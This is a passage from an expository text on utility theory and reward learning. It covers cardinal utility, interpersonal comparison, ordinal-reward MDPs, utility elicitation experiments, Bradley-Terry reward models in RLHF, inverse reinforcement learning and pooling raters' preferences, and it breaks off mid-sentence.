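Baumol's claim has considerable merit. Expected utility ranks lotteries, and any increasing transformation of it ranks them the same way. Raising e to the power of each expected utility gives 2.34 for the fast route and 2.23 for the slow one, so the fast route still ranks higher. But 2.34 is no longer the average of the transformed utilities of the fast route's outcomes, which is 2.46. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call the utilities of outcomes "relatively cardinal", meaning that they are unique up to positive affine transformation once we choose to represent preferences by averages. They think much of the quarrel arose because some economists took these utilities to be cardinal without that condition,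 while others thought they were only ordinal.

Utility differences should not be read as differences in satisfaction, for a separate reason that Baccelli and Mongin trace to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). The axioms mention only which lotteries the agent prefers, so the differences in utility describe its attitude to risk. Suppose a late parcel annoys two owners equally, but one of them also hates gambling with parcels. She might give up a certain late delivery only for a 90 per cent chance of a punctual one, while the other would accept 80 per cent. Their utilities for "late" are then 0.9 and 0.8, although lateness feels the same to both. An extra assumption could tie attitudes to risk to strength of feeling, but it would need its own defence.

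The philosopher Patrick Suppes hoped to measure strength of preference through choices. With Muriel Winet in 1955, he imagined a housewife with a toaster and a floor waxer, and asked whether she would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. To answer, she must compare two improvements, and neither involves risk. Baccelli and Mongin judge this the most promising of his approaches, though Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiment that had tried it. Another approach was to count how often a person picks one thing over another. In Savage's counterexample, a boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, and between the pony and a fancy bicycle, yet takes the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If frequencies measured differences in utility, the two tiny differences between the pony and each bicycle would have to add up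 to a large difference between the bicycles.

### Comparing and adding across agents

Each agent's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so utilities from different agents are not comparable as they stand. Suppose Ana and Ben share the robot. Ana's utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0, and Ben's are 1, 0.9 and 0. Ana prefers the fast route by 0.05 and Ben prefers the slow one by 0.05, so adding their utilities gives a tie at 1.70. Multiplying either person's utilities by 10 represents the same preferences but breaks the tie. If Ben's are multiplied, the slow route has the higher total, 9.80 to 9.35. If Ana's are multiplied instead, the fast route does, 9.35 to 8.90.

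Adding a constant to one person's utilities would not affect the comparison here, because it raises both totals equally. The comparison depends on the size of Ana's unit relative to Ben's. Saying which of them is worse off with a late parcel would also require matching the zero points of their scales.

A normalisation is a rule for matching the scales. One such rule sets each person's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0, which produces the tie. This rule assumes the gap between best and worst matters equally for everyone, even if a broken parcel would ruin Ana's business and only irritate Ben. We cannot tell from Ana's and Ben's preferences among lotteries whether that is fair, so whoever picks the rule is making an ethical judgement.

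Whitfill and Slocum normalise differently. For over 25,000 pairs of responses, they had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, then divided each labeller's figures by that labeller's standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that multiplying or dividing a utility function by a constant makes no difference. That holds for one person, but dividing different people's figures by different constants changes their relative weight in the pooled data. The division corrects for differences in how labellers use money, but it also erases real differences in how much they care about good answers. Whitfill and Slocum say they aim to capture only the developer's preference, without aggregating across people, and on that reading labellers are more like measuring instruments to calibrate.

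### Sequential choice with ordinal rewards

In a Markov decision process, the sizes of rewards matter even when nothing is random, because the return adds up rewards from different steps. Suppose an agent chooses between a good reward followed by none and two fair rewards in a row, with no discounting. If "good" is 3 and "fair" is 1, the first option has the higher return, 3 to 2. If "fair" is 2, the second option does, 4 to 3.

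Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can either collect a small reward at every step or go for a big reward, with a 50 per cent risk each time of landing in a state where it earns nothing on the next step. If the big, small and zero rewards are 2, 1 and 0, going for the big reward has an expected value of 3.2 and collecting the small one has a value of 2. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, the values are 16 and 18, so collecting the small reward becomes the better policy. A designer who knew only which reward was larger could have chosen either set of numbers.

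The order of the rewards is enough when there are only two reward levels. Weng (2012), in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, shows that any two numbers in the right order then give the same ranking of policies, provided that no history ends early. With three or more levels, the designer can set the highest to 1 and the lowest to 0, but the values in between still affect the ranking.

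One response is to count how often a policy earns each level of reward, discounting later steps, and to compare policies by these counts. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds this into Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state, by storing the expected frequency of each reward level instead of an expected sum. Comparing the counts by stochastic dominance requires no magnitudes, but Weng points out that it leaves too many policies unranked. He suggests choosing a benchmark mix of rewards and scoring a policy by the probability that a reward drawn from its own mix is at least as good as one drawn from the benchmark. Maximizing this score is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP in which the reward for each level is the share of the benchmark at or below it. The benchmark supplies the missing magnitudes, and Weng concedes that choosing one may be no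 easier than choosing rewards. It may be easier to explain, since people can understand a goal like "do better than last year's robot".

The quantile criterion doesn't use magnitudes. It ranks policies by the result at a fixed position in their distribution of results, such as the median or the tenth percentile. On the two routes above, the median result is "on time" for the fast route and "late" for the slow one, so a robot that goes by the median takes the fast route. At the tenth percentile, the result is "damaged" for the fast route and "late" for the slow one, so a robot that goes by the tenth percentile takes the slow route. The designer has to choose a percentile instead of a utility for "late". The criterion is crude because, by the median, a 49 per cent chance of damage is no worse than a 1 per cent chance, as long as the parcel otherwise arrives on time.

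Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, apply the quantile criterion to whole episodes, assuming only that the episodes can be ranked. Their algorithm picks a target level and finds the policy with the best chance of reaching it. This is an expected utility problem with a utility of 1 at or above the target and 0 below. If that chance is high enough for the chosen percentile, the algorithm raises the target; otherwise it lowers it. Each round halves the range, so the algorithm needs about ten rounds for a thousand levels. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same criterion in reinforcement learning.

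The resulting policies are more complicated than those for expected return because they have to track the reward the agent has accumulated so far. A robot that has already passed its target can play safe, while one that is behind may have to gamble. The criterion is also dynamically inconsistent. The plan that is best at the depot may include a turn at the bridge that is no longer best when the agent reapplies the criterion there. Gilbert and colleagues have the agent stick to its original plan.

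Some recent methods use neither rewards nor a reward model. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) describes earlier work that scores each attempt at a task by the share of other attempts in the same group that it beats. Under this score, a narrow win counts as much as a large one. The other attempts serve as a benchmark much like Weng's, but this benchmark changes as the policy improves. The paper also examines how to assign credit to single steps from comparisons alone.

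## Building a utility function by asking about gambles

In the proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the owner's utility of 0.8 for a late parcel came from her answer to a question about a gamble. Decision analysts, who use expected utility theory to advise people, call this kind of questioning utility elicitation.

### Varying the chance or varying the sure amount

In a probability-equivalent question, the interviewer offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, then varies only the chance of the best one until the person is indifferent. That chance is the utility of the certain outcome. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) give a typical medical version in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, in which a pill either cures a patient's condition or causes a painless death. Few people immediately know their point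 of indifference, so the interviewer approaches it through a series of choices, and the result depends partly on their order.

A certainty-equivalent question keeps the gamble the same and varies a sure amount until the agent considers the two equally good. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the square root of the amount in euros, and it faces an even chance of receiving 0 or 100 euros. The expected utility is 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5, which is also the utility of 25 euros. The certainty equivalent is therefore 25 euros, compared with an expected value of 50 euros.

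An interviewer who did not know the formula could recover the curve from such answers. If 0 euros has utility 0 and 100 euros has utility 1, then 25 euros has utility 0.5. The agent's certainty equivalent for an even chance of 0 or 25 euros is 6.25 euros, so 6.25 euros has utility 0.25. Its certainty equivalent for an even chance of 25 or 100 euros is 56.25 euros, so 56.25 euros has utility 0.75. Probability-equivalent questions would give the same curve, since this agent is indifferent between 25 euros and a 50 per cent chance of 100.

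Asking people to rate each outcome from 0 to 100 would be easier, but the ratings might not be enough for choosing between gambles. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, point out that even a perfect expected utility maximiser might give ratings that are some other increasing function of its utilities.

### Risk aversion as curvature

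An agent is risk-averse if it prefers receiving a gamble's expected value for certain to taking the gamble. For an expected utility maximiser, this depends only on the shape of its utility function. A square-root utility function flattens as the amount grows, so moving from 50 euros to 100 adds 2.9 to utility, while moving from 50 to 0 subtracts 7.1. An agent with a straight-line utility function is risk-neutral and values the gamble at 50 euros. An agent whose utility is the square of the amount is risk-seeking and values it at about 71 euros.

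The second derivative u″ describes how sharply a utility function bends, but its size depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. The Arrow-Pratt measure, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, removes the unit by dividing by the slope:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

For square-root utility, A(x) = 1/(2x), so the agent is less averse to a bet of a given size as it gets richer. Bernoulli's logarithm gives 1/x, twice the risk aversion at every level of wealth.

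The measure also gives an estimate of the risk premium, the amount an agent would give up to avoid a gamble. For a small gamble with an average gain of zero, the premium is about half the variance times A(x). Suppose an agent with square-root utility has 100 euros and an equal chance of winning or losing 10. The variance is 100 and A(100) is 1/200, so the premium is about 0.25 euros, close to the exact figure of 0.2506. For the gamble between 0 and 100 euros, the approximation gives 12.5 euros, only half the true premium of 25, because the curve's bend varies too much over such a wide range.

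### People give inconsistent answers

Suppose someone says that an even chance of 0 or 100 euros is worth 40 euros to them. The interviewer later offers them 40 euros for certain and asks what chance of winning 100 euros, and otherwise nothing, would be equally good. They should say 50 per cent, whatever the shape of their utility function. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, asked linked questions of this kind in both orders, for gains and for losses, and found serious inconsistencies in all four experiments. Random errors could bias the answers, but not in the pattern Hershey and Schoemaker observed.

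Hershey and Schoemaker suggest that the sure amount changes the point from which people count gains and losses. A person offered 40 euros may start to think of the money as already theirs, so the gamble becomes a chance to win 60 or lose 40, and they demand better odds. The two researchers also considered anchoring, regret and three other psychological explanations, and concluded that none of the five could account for the pattern by itself.

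Wakker and Deneffe propose asking about two gambles instead. In their main experiment, participants imagined having one of two diseases and choosing an operation before doctors could tell which one they had. With disease 1, the common operation gave 5 more years of life and the new one gave 2. With disease 2, the common operation gave 6 years, and participants stated how many years the new one would have to give for them to be indifferent between the two operations.

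Suppose a participant answers 11. The interviewer then replaces the 6 years with 11 and asks again, and the participant answers 17. If p is the probability of disease 2, the two answers imply

p × [u(11) − u(6)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)]

p × [u(17) − u(11)] = (1 − p) × [u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are the same, so going from 6 to 11 years adds as much utility as going from 11 to 17. This procedure, called the trade-off method, doesn't require the interviewer to know p. It also works if the participant gives the disease more or less weight than its probability warrants, as long as the weight is the same in every question.

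Wakker and Deneffe put four such questions to 54 students and medical residents, and analysed the answers of 41. Each answer marks another equal step in utility, so if 6 years has utility 0 and the fourth answer (31.5 years on average) has utility 1, the first three answers have utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The participants then answered certainty-equivalent questions over the same range, and 20 of them also answered probability-equivalent questions about their own first three answers.

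| Average answer | Utility 0.25 | Utility 0.50 | Utility 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, trade-off questions | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years, certainty-equivalent questions | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Chance, probability-equivalent questions | 0.535 | 0.698 | 0.875 |

If the participants had maximised expected utility, the first two rows would match and the chances would be 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The difference could easily change the choice of treatment. Suppose a decision aid compares 11.3 years for certain with an even chance of 6 or 31.5 years. It should recommend the gamble if 11.3 years has a utility of 0.25, but the certain years if the utility is 0.535.

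A second experiment asked researchers and students about imaginary investments, and the trade-off and certainty-equivalent answers did not differ significantly. The chances were 0.358, 0.563 and 0.793, which were closer to the predictions but still significantly too high.

These experiments show that the methods disagree, but not which of them is right. Wakker and Deneffe argue that people give extra weight to certainty, which distorts both standard methods, and that being asked for a probability makes people pay more attention to risk. Their method uses no guaranteed outcomes, and they prove that it gives correct utilities under two leading theories of how people distort probabilities. However, the participants always answered the trade-off questions first and the probability questions last, so order or fatigue may have contributed to the disagreement.

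The trade-off method also takes more questions, and each question depends on the previous answer, so an early mistake affects the later answers. Wakker and Deneffe suggest repeating the sequence with a different pair of years for disease 1 and asking clients to resolve any contradictions. A client who revises her answers is partly forming her preferences during the interview, so the result does not purely measure what she wanted beforehand.

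### Utilities over several attributes

An autonomous taxi's operator cares about both punctuality, t, and energy saving, e. Suppose each runs from 0 at worst to 1 at best, and the operator's utility is

u(t, e) = 0.6t + 0.3e + 0.1te

A gamble with an even chance of both attributes at their best or both at their worst has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A gamble with an even chance of perfect punctuality with no energy saving, or perfect energy saving with no punctuality, has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The expected utilities differ even though each attribute, taken separately, has the same even chance of being at its best in both gambles.

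An additive utility function, which is a weighted sum of separate utilities for each attribute, would give the two gambles the same expected utility. The operator prefers the first because of the term 0.1te, which adds utility only when the taxi achieves some of both t and e. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a theorem by Peter Fishburn that generalizes this test. In the simplest case, a utility function is additive exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that have the same probabilities for each attribute taken separately.

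Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the standard treatment of less restrictive cases. It relies on two conditions, which Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines as follows:

- An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles over that attribute alone stay the same at every level of the others.
- A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the trade-offs between the two stay the same at every level of the others.

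The taxi's punctuality is utility independent of energy saving. At any given e, the operator's utility is (0.6 + 0.1e)t + 0.3e, which is a positive affine transformation of t, so preferences among gambles over punctuality don't change with e. Energy saving is likewise utility independent of punctuality. Preferential independence can fail once the operator also considers comfort. Passengers want a rough ride to end, so the operator may be willing to use more energy to save a minute than it would on a smooth ride.

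With two attributes, utility independence in both directions guarantees that the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. With three or more, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of all the others and that every pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The two forms are

Additive: u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ

Multiplicative: 1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

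Here u₁ is the utility of the first attribute alone, from 0 to 1, and k₁ is the utility of an outcome with that attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. The additive form applies if these constants sum to 1. Otherwise the multiplicative form applies, and k is the value that gives the best overall outcome a utility of 1. The taxi's constants are 0.6 and 0.3, so k is 5/9, and multiplying out the brackets gives the formula above. If the constants sum to more than 1, k is negative and each attribute partly makes up for the lack of the other, so the operator would prefer the gamble that always delivers one of the two.

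These forms make the interview much shorter. Four attributes with five levels each give 625 possible outcomes, so asking about all but the best and worst would take 623 probability-equivalent questions. With either form, the operator answers only 16 questions: three for each attribute's middle levels and one for each of the four constants.

Keeney suggests that the forms may be good approximations even when the conditions don't hold exactly. He also describes a test of a more flexible formula, in which Yntema and Klem asked 20 US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. They then compared each pilot's choices in 40 pairs of situations with the choices the pilot's utility function implied, and found the results satisfactory. But the pilots chose between definite situations, so the comparison tested only how well the functions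 ranked those situations, not how well they would predict choices between gambles.

### Letting software choose the questions

A program that advises someone can often find the best action without learning their whole utility function. Chajewska and colleagues start from a probability distribution over possible utility functions, estimated from people who have already been through the interview. Their program calculates how much each possible question would improve its decision on average:

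Value of a question = P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

In the earlier example, the program chooses between a fast route with an expected utility of 0.85 and a slow route that always delivers late. If the program knows only that the owner's utility for "late" lies between 0.6 and 1, with every value equally likely, the slow route's expected utility is the average, 0.8. The program would therefore recommend the fast route.

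The program could ask whether she prefers a late parcel to a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of a punctual parcel and a 15 per cent chance of a damaged one. There is a 37.5 per cent chance that she does, in which case her utility for "late" averages 0.925 and the slow route is better. Otherwise the program recommends the fast route, which has an expected utility of 0.85. Asking therefore raises the expected utility from 0.85 to 0.375 × 0.925 + 0.625 × 0.85, or about 0.878, so the question is worth 0.028. The same question with a 65 per cent chance of a punctual parcel is worth nothing, because the program would recommend the fast route after either answer.

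The first question settles the choice because the two routes tie at 0.85. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent under the distribution, the most valuable question about any outcome is always at a value where two strategies tie. The program therefore needs to compare only a limited number of questions. It looks one question ahead, because considering every sequence of questions would take too long, and stops when the expected loss from its recommendation is small enough.

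They tested the program on decisions about prenatal testing, using 51 utility functions from pregnant women and a model with 108 outcomes. With a loose stopping rule, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average utility loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst loss was 0.28, which is large for a medical decision. With a stricter rule, the program asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the worst loss fell to 0.087.

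Boutilier and colleagues' program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unknown utility, so it doesn't need a probability distribution. It calculates each option's maximum regret, the most the user could lose by taking that option instead of the best alternative. In the robot example, the fast route's maximum regret is 0.15, reached if "late" has utility 1. The slow route's is 0.25, reached if "late" has utility 0.6. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, here the fast route, and asks further questions to reduce that regret.

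In the most successful strategy that Boutilier and colleagues tested, the system asks about the utilities that affect either its current recommendation or the alternative that the user might most regret missing. They tried this on a simulated car-rental service whose utility function had 150 unknown numbers. Maximum regret started at about 18 per cent of the best achievable utility, fell below 2 per cent after 80 questions, and was almost zero after 160.

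This criterion, called minimax regret, can be too cautious because it gives an unlikely utility function as much influence as a likely one. Boutilier and colleagues reply that reasonable probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain, and that a few well-chosen questions remove most of the regret. They also report that clients in procurement want a guaranteed limit on how much money they might forgo, which a low average loss does not provide.

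That guarantee depends on accurate answers, and the simulated users never made a mistake. If a real user overstates her utility for "late", the program may raise its lower bound above the true value and then report a small maximum regret for a poor recommendation. It would not detect the error, because it never asks a question that could contradict an earlier answer. Biases in people's answers therefore matter more here than in a long interview with repeated checks. However, questions far from the point of indifference are easier to answer correctly, and in the prenatal study the questions were on average 0.21 away from it.

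A language model could conduct the interview in ordinary conversation while one of these programs chose the questions. The model would describe each gamble in words and turn a reply such as "I'd rather it came late than risk the china" into a bound on a utility. The conversation might feel less artificial than a questionnaire, but if the model misread a vague reply, the bound would be as wrong as one from a mistaken answer.

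## Learning a utility function from comparisons and behaviour

Developers of language models show a rater, who may be a person or another language model, two responses to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. They rarely ask raters about gambles. They fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, to many recorded preferences, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. When the raters are people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

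### Fitting scores to comparisons

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and assumes that a rater's choice between A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of d. If the scores are equal, each option has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Raters prefer A about 73 per cent of the time when its score is higher by 1, 88 per cent when it is higher by 2, and 95 per cent when it is higher by 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call the same formula the binary logit model.

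To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, which for each comparison is

Loss = −log P(the chosen response preferred to the rejected one)

Suppose the reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all comparisons. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, the average loss for this pair is lowest when A scores about 1 point higher than B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) analyses this as a form of logistic regression, in which the reward model learns to predict which of two responses the rater picked.

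Adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If every rater prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of A and B grows, so no finite gap is best. A small penalty on large scores prevents this, but the size of the gap then depends partly on the penalty.

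### The scale comes from the raters' errors

The scores look like cardinal utilities because the sizes of the differences between them are meaningful in the model. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived those sizes from choices among lotteries, whereas here they come from the assumption that raters choose inconsistently, and do so more often when two responses are close in value.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a rater who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the options, but that, oddly, one who makes logistic mistakes also reveals how far apart the options are in utility. This requires the rater to judge each pair often enough for an observer to learn exactly how frequently the rater picks each option.

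Without informative mistakes, the data can contain too little information to choose between two language models, as in the earlier medical correction example. Whitfill and Slocum prove this using two developers who agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which model is better. Because the developers give identical comparisons, no training algorithm can satisfy both.

The result also depends on the shape of the noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in the 1920s that a person's impression of each option varies around its true value according to a normal distribution. If we set the unit so that a 73 per cent preference means a difference of 1 in both models, an 88 per cent preference means a difference of 2 under Bradley-Terry and 1.9 under Thurstone. At 99.9 per cent, the difference is 6.9 under Bradley-Terry and 5.0 under Thurstone. Distinguishing the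 two models at that extreme would take thousands of comparisons of the same pair.

Observed choices can contradict either model. Bradley-Terry implies that if 73 per cent prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, then 88 per cent should prefer A to C. The boy in Savage's example wavered between a pony and each of two bicycles but never between the bicycles, and his choices would contradict Bradley-Terry.

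Score differences depend on how reliably raters can tell which answer is better. If raters can easily check answers to arithmetic problems but have to guess which of two poems is better, a small improvement in arithmetic may produce a larger score difference than a great improvement in poetry. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares using one scale across such different prompts to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker.

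### Using the scores for gambles

Suppose a coding assistant can make a modest repair to a program, which always works, or attempt a complete rewrite, which is excellent 30 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the program broken. Raters prefer the repair to a broken program only 73 per cent of the time, because many don't run the code. They prefer an excellent rewrite to the repair 95 per cent of the time. If a broken program scores 0, the repair scores 1 and the excellent rewrite 4. Attempting the rewrite then has an expected score of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, above the repair's 1, so training favours attempting the rewrite.

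Now suppose the developer tells the raters to run every program, and 99 per cent of them then prefer the repair to a broken program. This difference gives the repair a score of 4.6 and raises the excellent rewrite's score to about 7.6. The attempt's expected score is now about 2.3, so training favours the repair. The raters' more careful checking has raised the lowest chance of success at which the assistant should gamble from 25 per cent to about 61 per cent, although the value of each program to its user has not changed.

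If the model fits, the scores let a developer predict other choices between pairs of responses, and pick the best response when the results are certain. To use the scores for gambles, the developer must also assume that the quantity behind the raters' errors is their von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. RLHF relies on this assumption whenever it maximises the expected score of uncertain results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns more generally that fitting rewards to one objective and using them for another can lead to worse policies. A developer could test the assumption by asking some users whether they prefer the certain repair or the 30 per cent chance.

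### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Reward functions can also be inferred from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes a policy and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) suggests using this to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what natural systems optimise.

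Suppose the delivery robot watches a human courier who always carries china through the quiet streets. That route could be optimal under a reward for intact deliveries, a penalty for cobbles or a bonus for passing the bakery. It would also be optimal under a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem, that many rewards fit the same behaviour, degeneracy.

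Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit an observed policy. If the reward depends only on the current state, it is the same whichever action the courier takes there, so it doesn't affect the comparison between actions. As Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the courier's action is then optimal exactly when the expected value of the next state is at least as high as it would be under any other action. This gives a list of inequalities, which many reward functions satisfy. Ng and Russell suggest picking one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin. They also add a penalty that, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, encourages rewards that are zero in all but a few states. These are reasonable ways to choose among the rewards that fit, but a simple reward that fits the courier's behaviour may still differ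 from the courier's own.

Later methods assume that the demonstrator makes mistakes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Gleave and Toyer, describes the method in its title as the most popular of these in 2022. In a simpler relative, the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with the expected return it allows. If the courier takes the cobbles on 12 trips in 100, an observer using this model can infer that the quiet streets are better by about 2 units of return, the same difference that an 88 per cent preference between two responses implies. The size of the difference again depends on an assumption about errors.

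### Changes of reward that leave optimal behaviour unchanged

An ambiguous reward function is often good enough, because many different reward functions have the same optimal policies. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's expected return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

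γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Terminal states, in which an episode ends, must have potential 0. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 20 at the depot, 50 at the bridge, 80 in the customer's street and 0 after delivery. The three moves then earn extra rewards of 25, 22 and −80. Their discounted sum is 25 + 0.9 × 22 − 0.81 × 80 = −20, which is minus the potential of the depot. Every other route from the depot to the customer gives the same total, because the potentials of the states in between cancel out. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, but during training the robot earns extra reward for progress before it makes the delivery. By contrast, a simple bonus for crossing the bridge towards the customer would reward the robot for going back and crossing it again.

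A third change moves reward between the possible results of the same action without changing the average. Suppose the cobbles break half of all parcels. The average reward for taking the cobbles is 5 whether the reward is 10 for an intact parcel and 0 for a broken one, or the reverse. If nothing else changes, the same policies are optimal in both cases.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is also harmless if every episode lasts equally long or never ends, but it can change which action is best when episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot's episode ends when it makes a delivery, which takes three steps by the bridge and five through the park. The robot earns 10 for the delivery and loses 1 at every step, with no discounting, so its return is 7 by the bridge and 5 through the park. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes the returns to 13 and 15, so the robot should now take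 the longer route. If it can drive in circles without delivering, it should do so forever, because each extra step now adds 1 to its return.

The mistake is easy to make because adding a constant to a utility function does not change the agent's choices. But that constant is added once to each complete outcome, whereas a constant added at every step adds more to a long history than to a short one. Here it adds 6 to the route by the bridge and 10 to the route through the park. No choice of potentials could have this effect, because shaping adds the same total to every route from the depot to the customer.

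Comparisons may fail to reveal such a constant. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers data sets in which the two clips in each pair are equally long. If raters judge clips by total reward, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes both totals equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The fitted reward could therefore contain any constant, which would then influence whether the trained robot hurries or dawdles.

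### What each kind of data can determine

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of a reward function different kinds of data determine, given unlimited data and a correct model of the person who provides them. In every case in the table, the data also don't determine the reward for moves that the agent can never make.

| Data | Changes of reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
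| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between possible results of an action |
| Comparisons of complete histories, with logistic noise | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Comparisons of pieces of history of any length, with logistic noise | None |
| Preferences among lotteries over complete histories | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and multiplication by a positive number |

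Preferences over lotteries do not determine the unit of reward, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would suggest. Noisy comparisons determine it only because Skalse and colleagues treat the amount of noise as known. The result in the fourth row requires very flexible comparisons, including ones between a single step and an empty history, so it does not apply to comparisons between clips of equal length.

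Most of these data are sufficient to find an optimal policy in the environment where they were collected. Noiseless comparisons are an exception because a ranking alone doesn't determine which risks an agent should take, as with the two routes.

Moving to a new environment is harder. Suppose the robot learned from a courier's behaviour in a town where the cobbles break half of all parcels, and its learned reward is 10 for a broken parcel and 0 for an intact one. In a town with worse cobbles, the robot would seek out the cobbles. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data leave this kind of ambiguity, an action's average reward in the new environment could take any value if the probabilities of its possible results have changed. Comparisons of histories avoid this failure, since a rater who sees the broken parcel will rate that history lower.

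These theorems describe the best case. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, so a real algorithm may learn the wrong reward function even with unlimited data.

### When raters disagree

So far, one set of preferences has produced all the data, but in practice developers pool the judgements of many raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the rater's identity as a form of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that if the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response wins against the others. The name comes from a voting rule that orders candidates in the same way.

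Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and the same share with C. B wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most raters prefer A. Without C, which nobody ranks first, it would rank A first. So the model's ranking of two responses can depend on which others are in the data set.

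The majority could also get A, its preferred option, ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which voting researchers already knew from the Borda rule.

A more serious concern is that the scores can diverge from average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Suppose they are 80 per cent of the raters and give utilities of 0.5 to a response about the grant and 0.6 to one without it, while the other 20 per cent give them 1 and 0. The response about the grant has the higher average utility, 0.60 to 0.48, but loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns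 to leave the grant out. (Averaging utilities in this way assumes that the raters' scales are comparable, which their choices cannot establish.)

The two rankings agree if the disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that otherwise no method of turning comparisons into scores can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data. Their theorem assumes that each rater's choices follow that rater's utilities exactly, so it leaves open whether noisy choices would help. They also note that the Borda count's low weight on extreme utilities can be an advantage, because letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide would be dangerous.

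Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, allow noisy choices and measure the loss. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with score differences equal to β times utility differences. The distortion of a training method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

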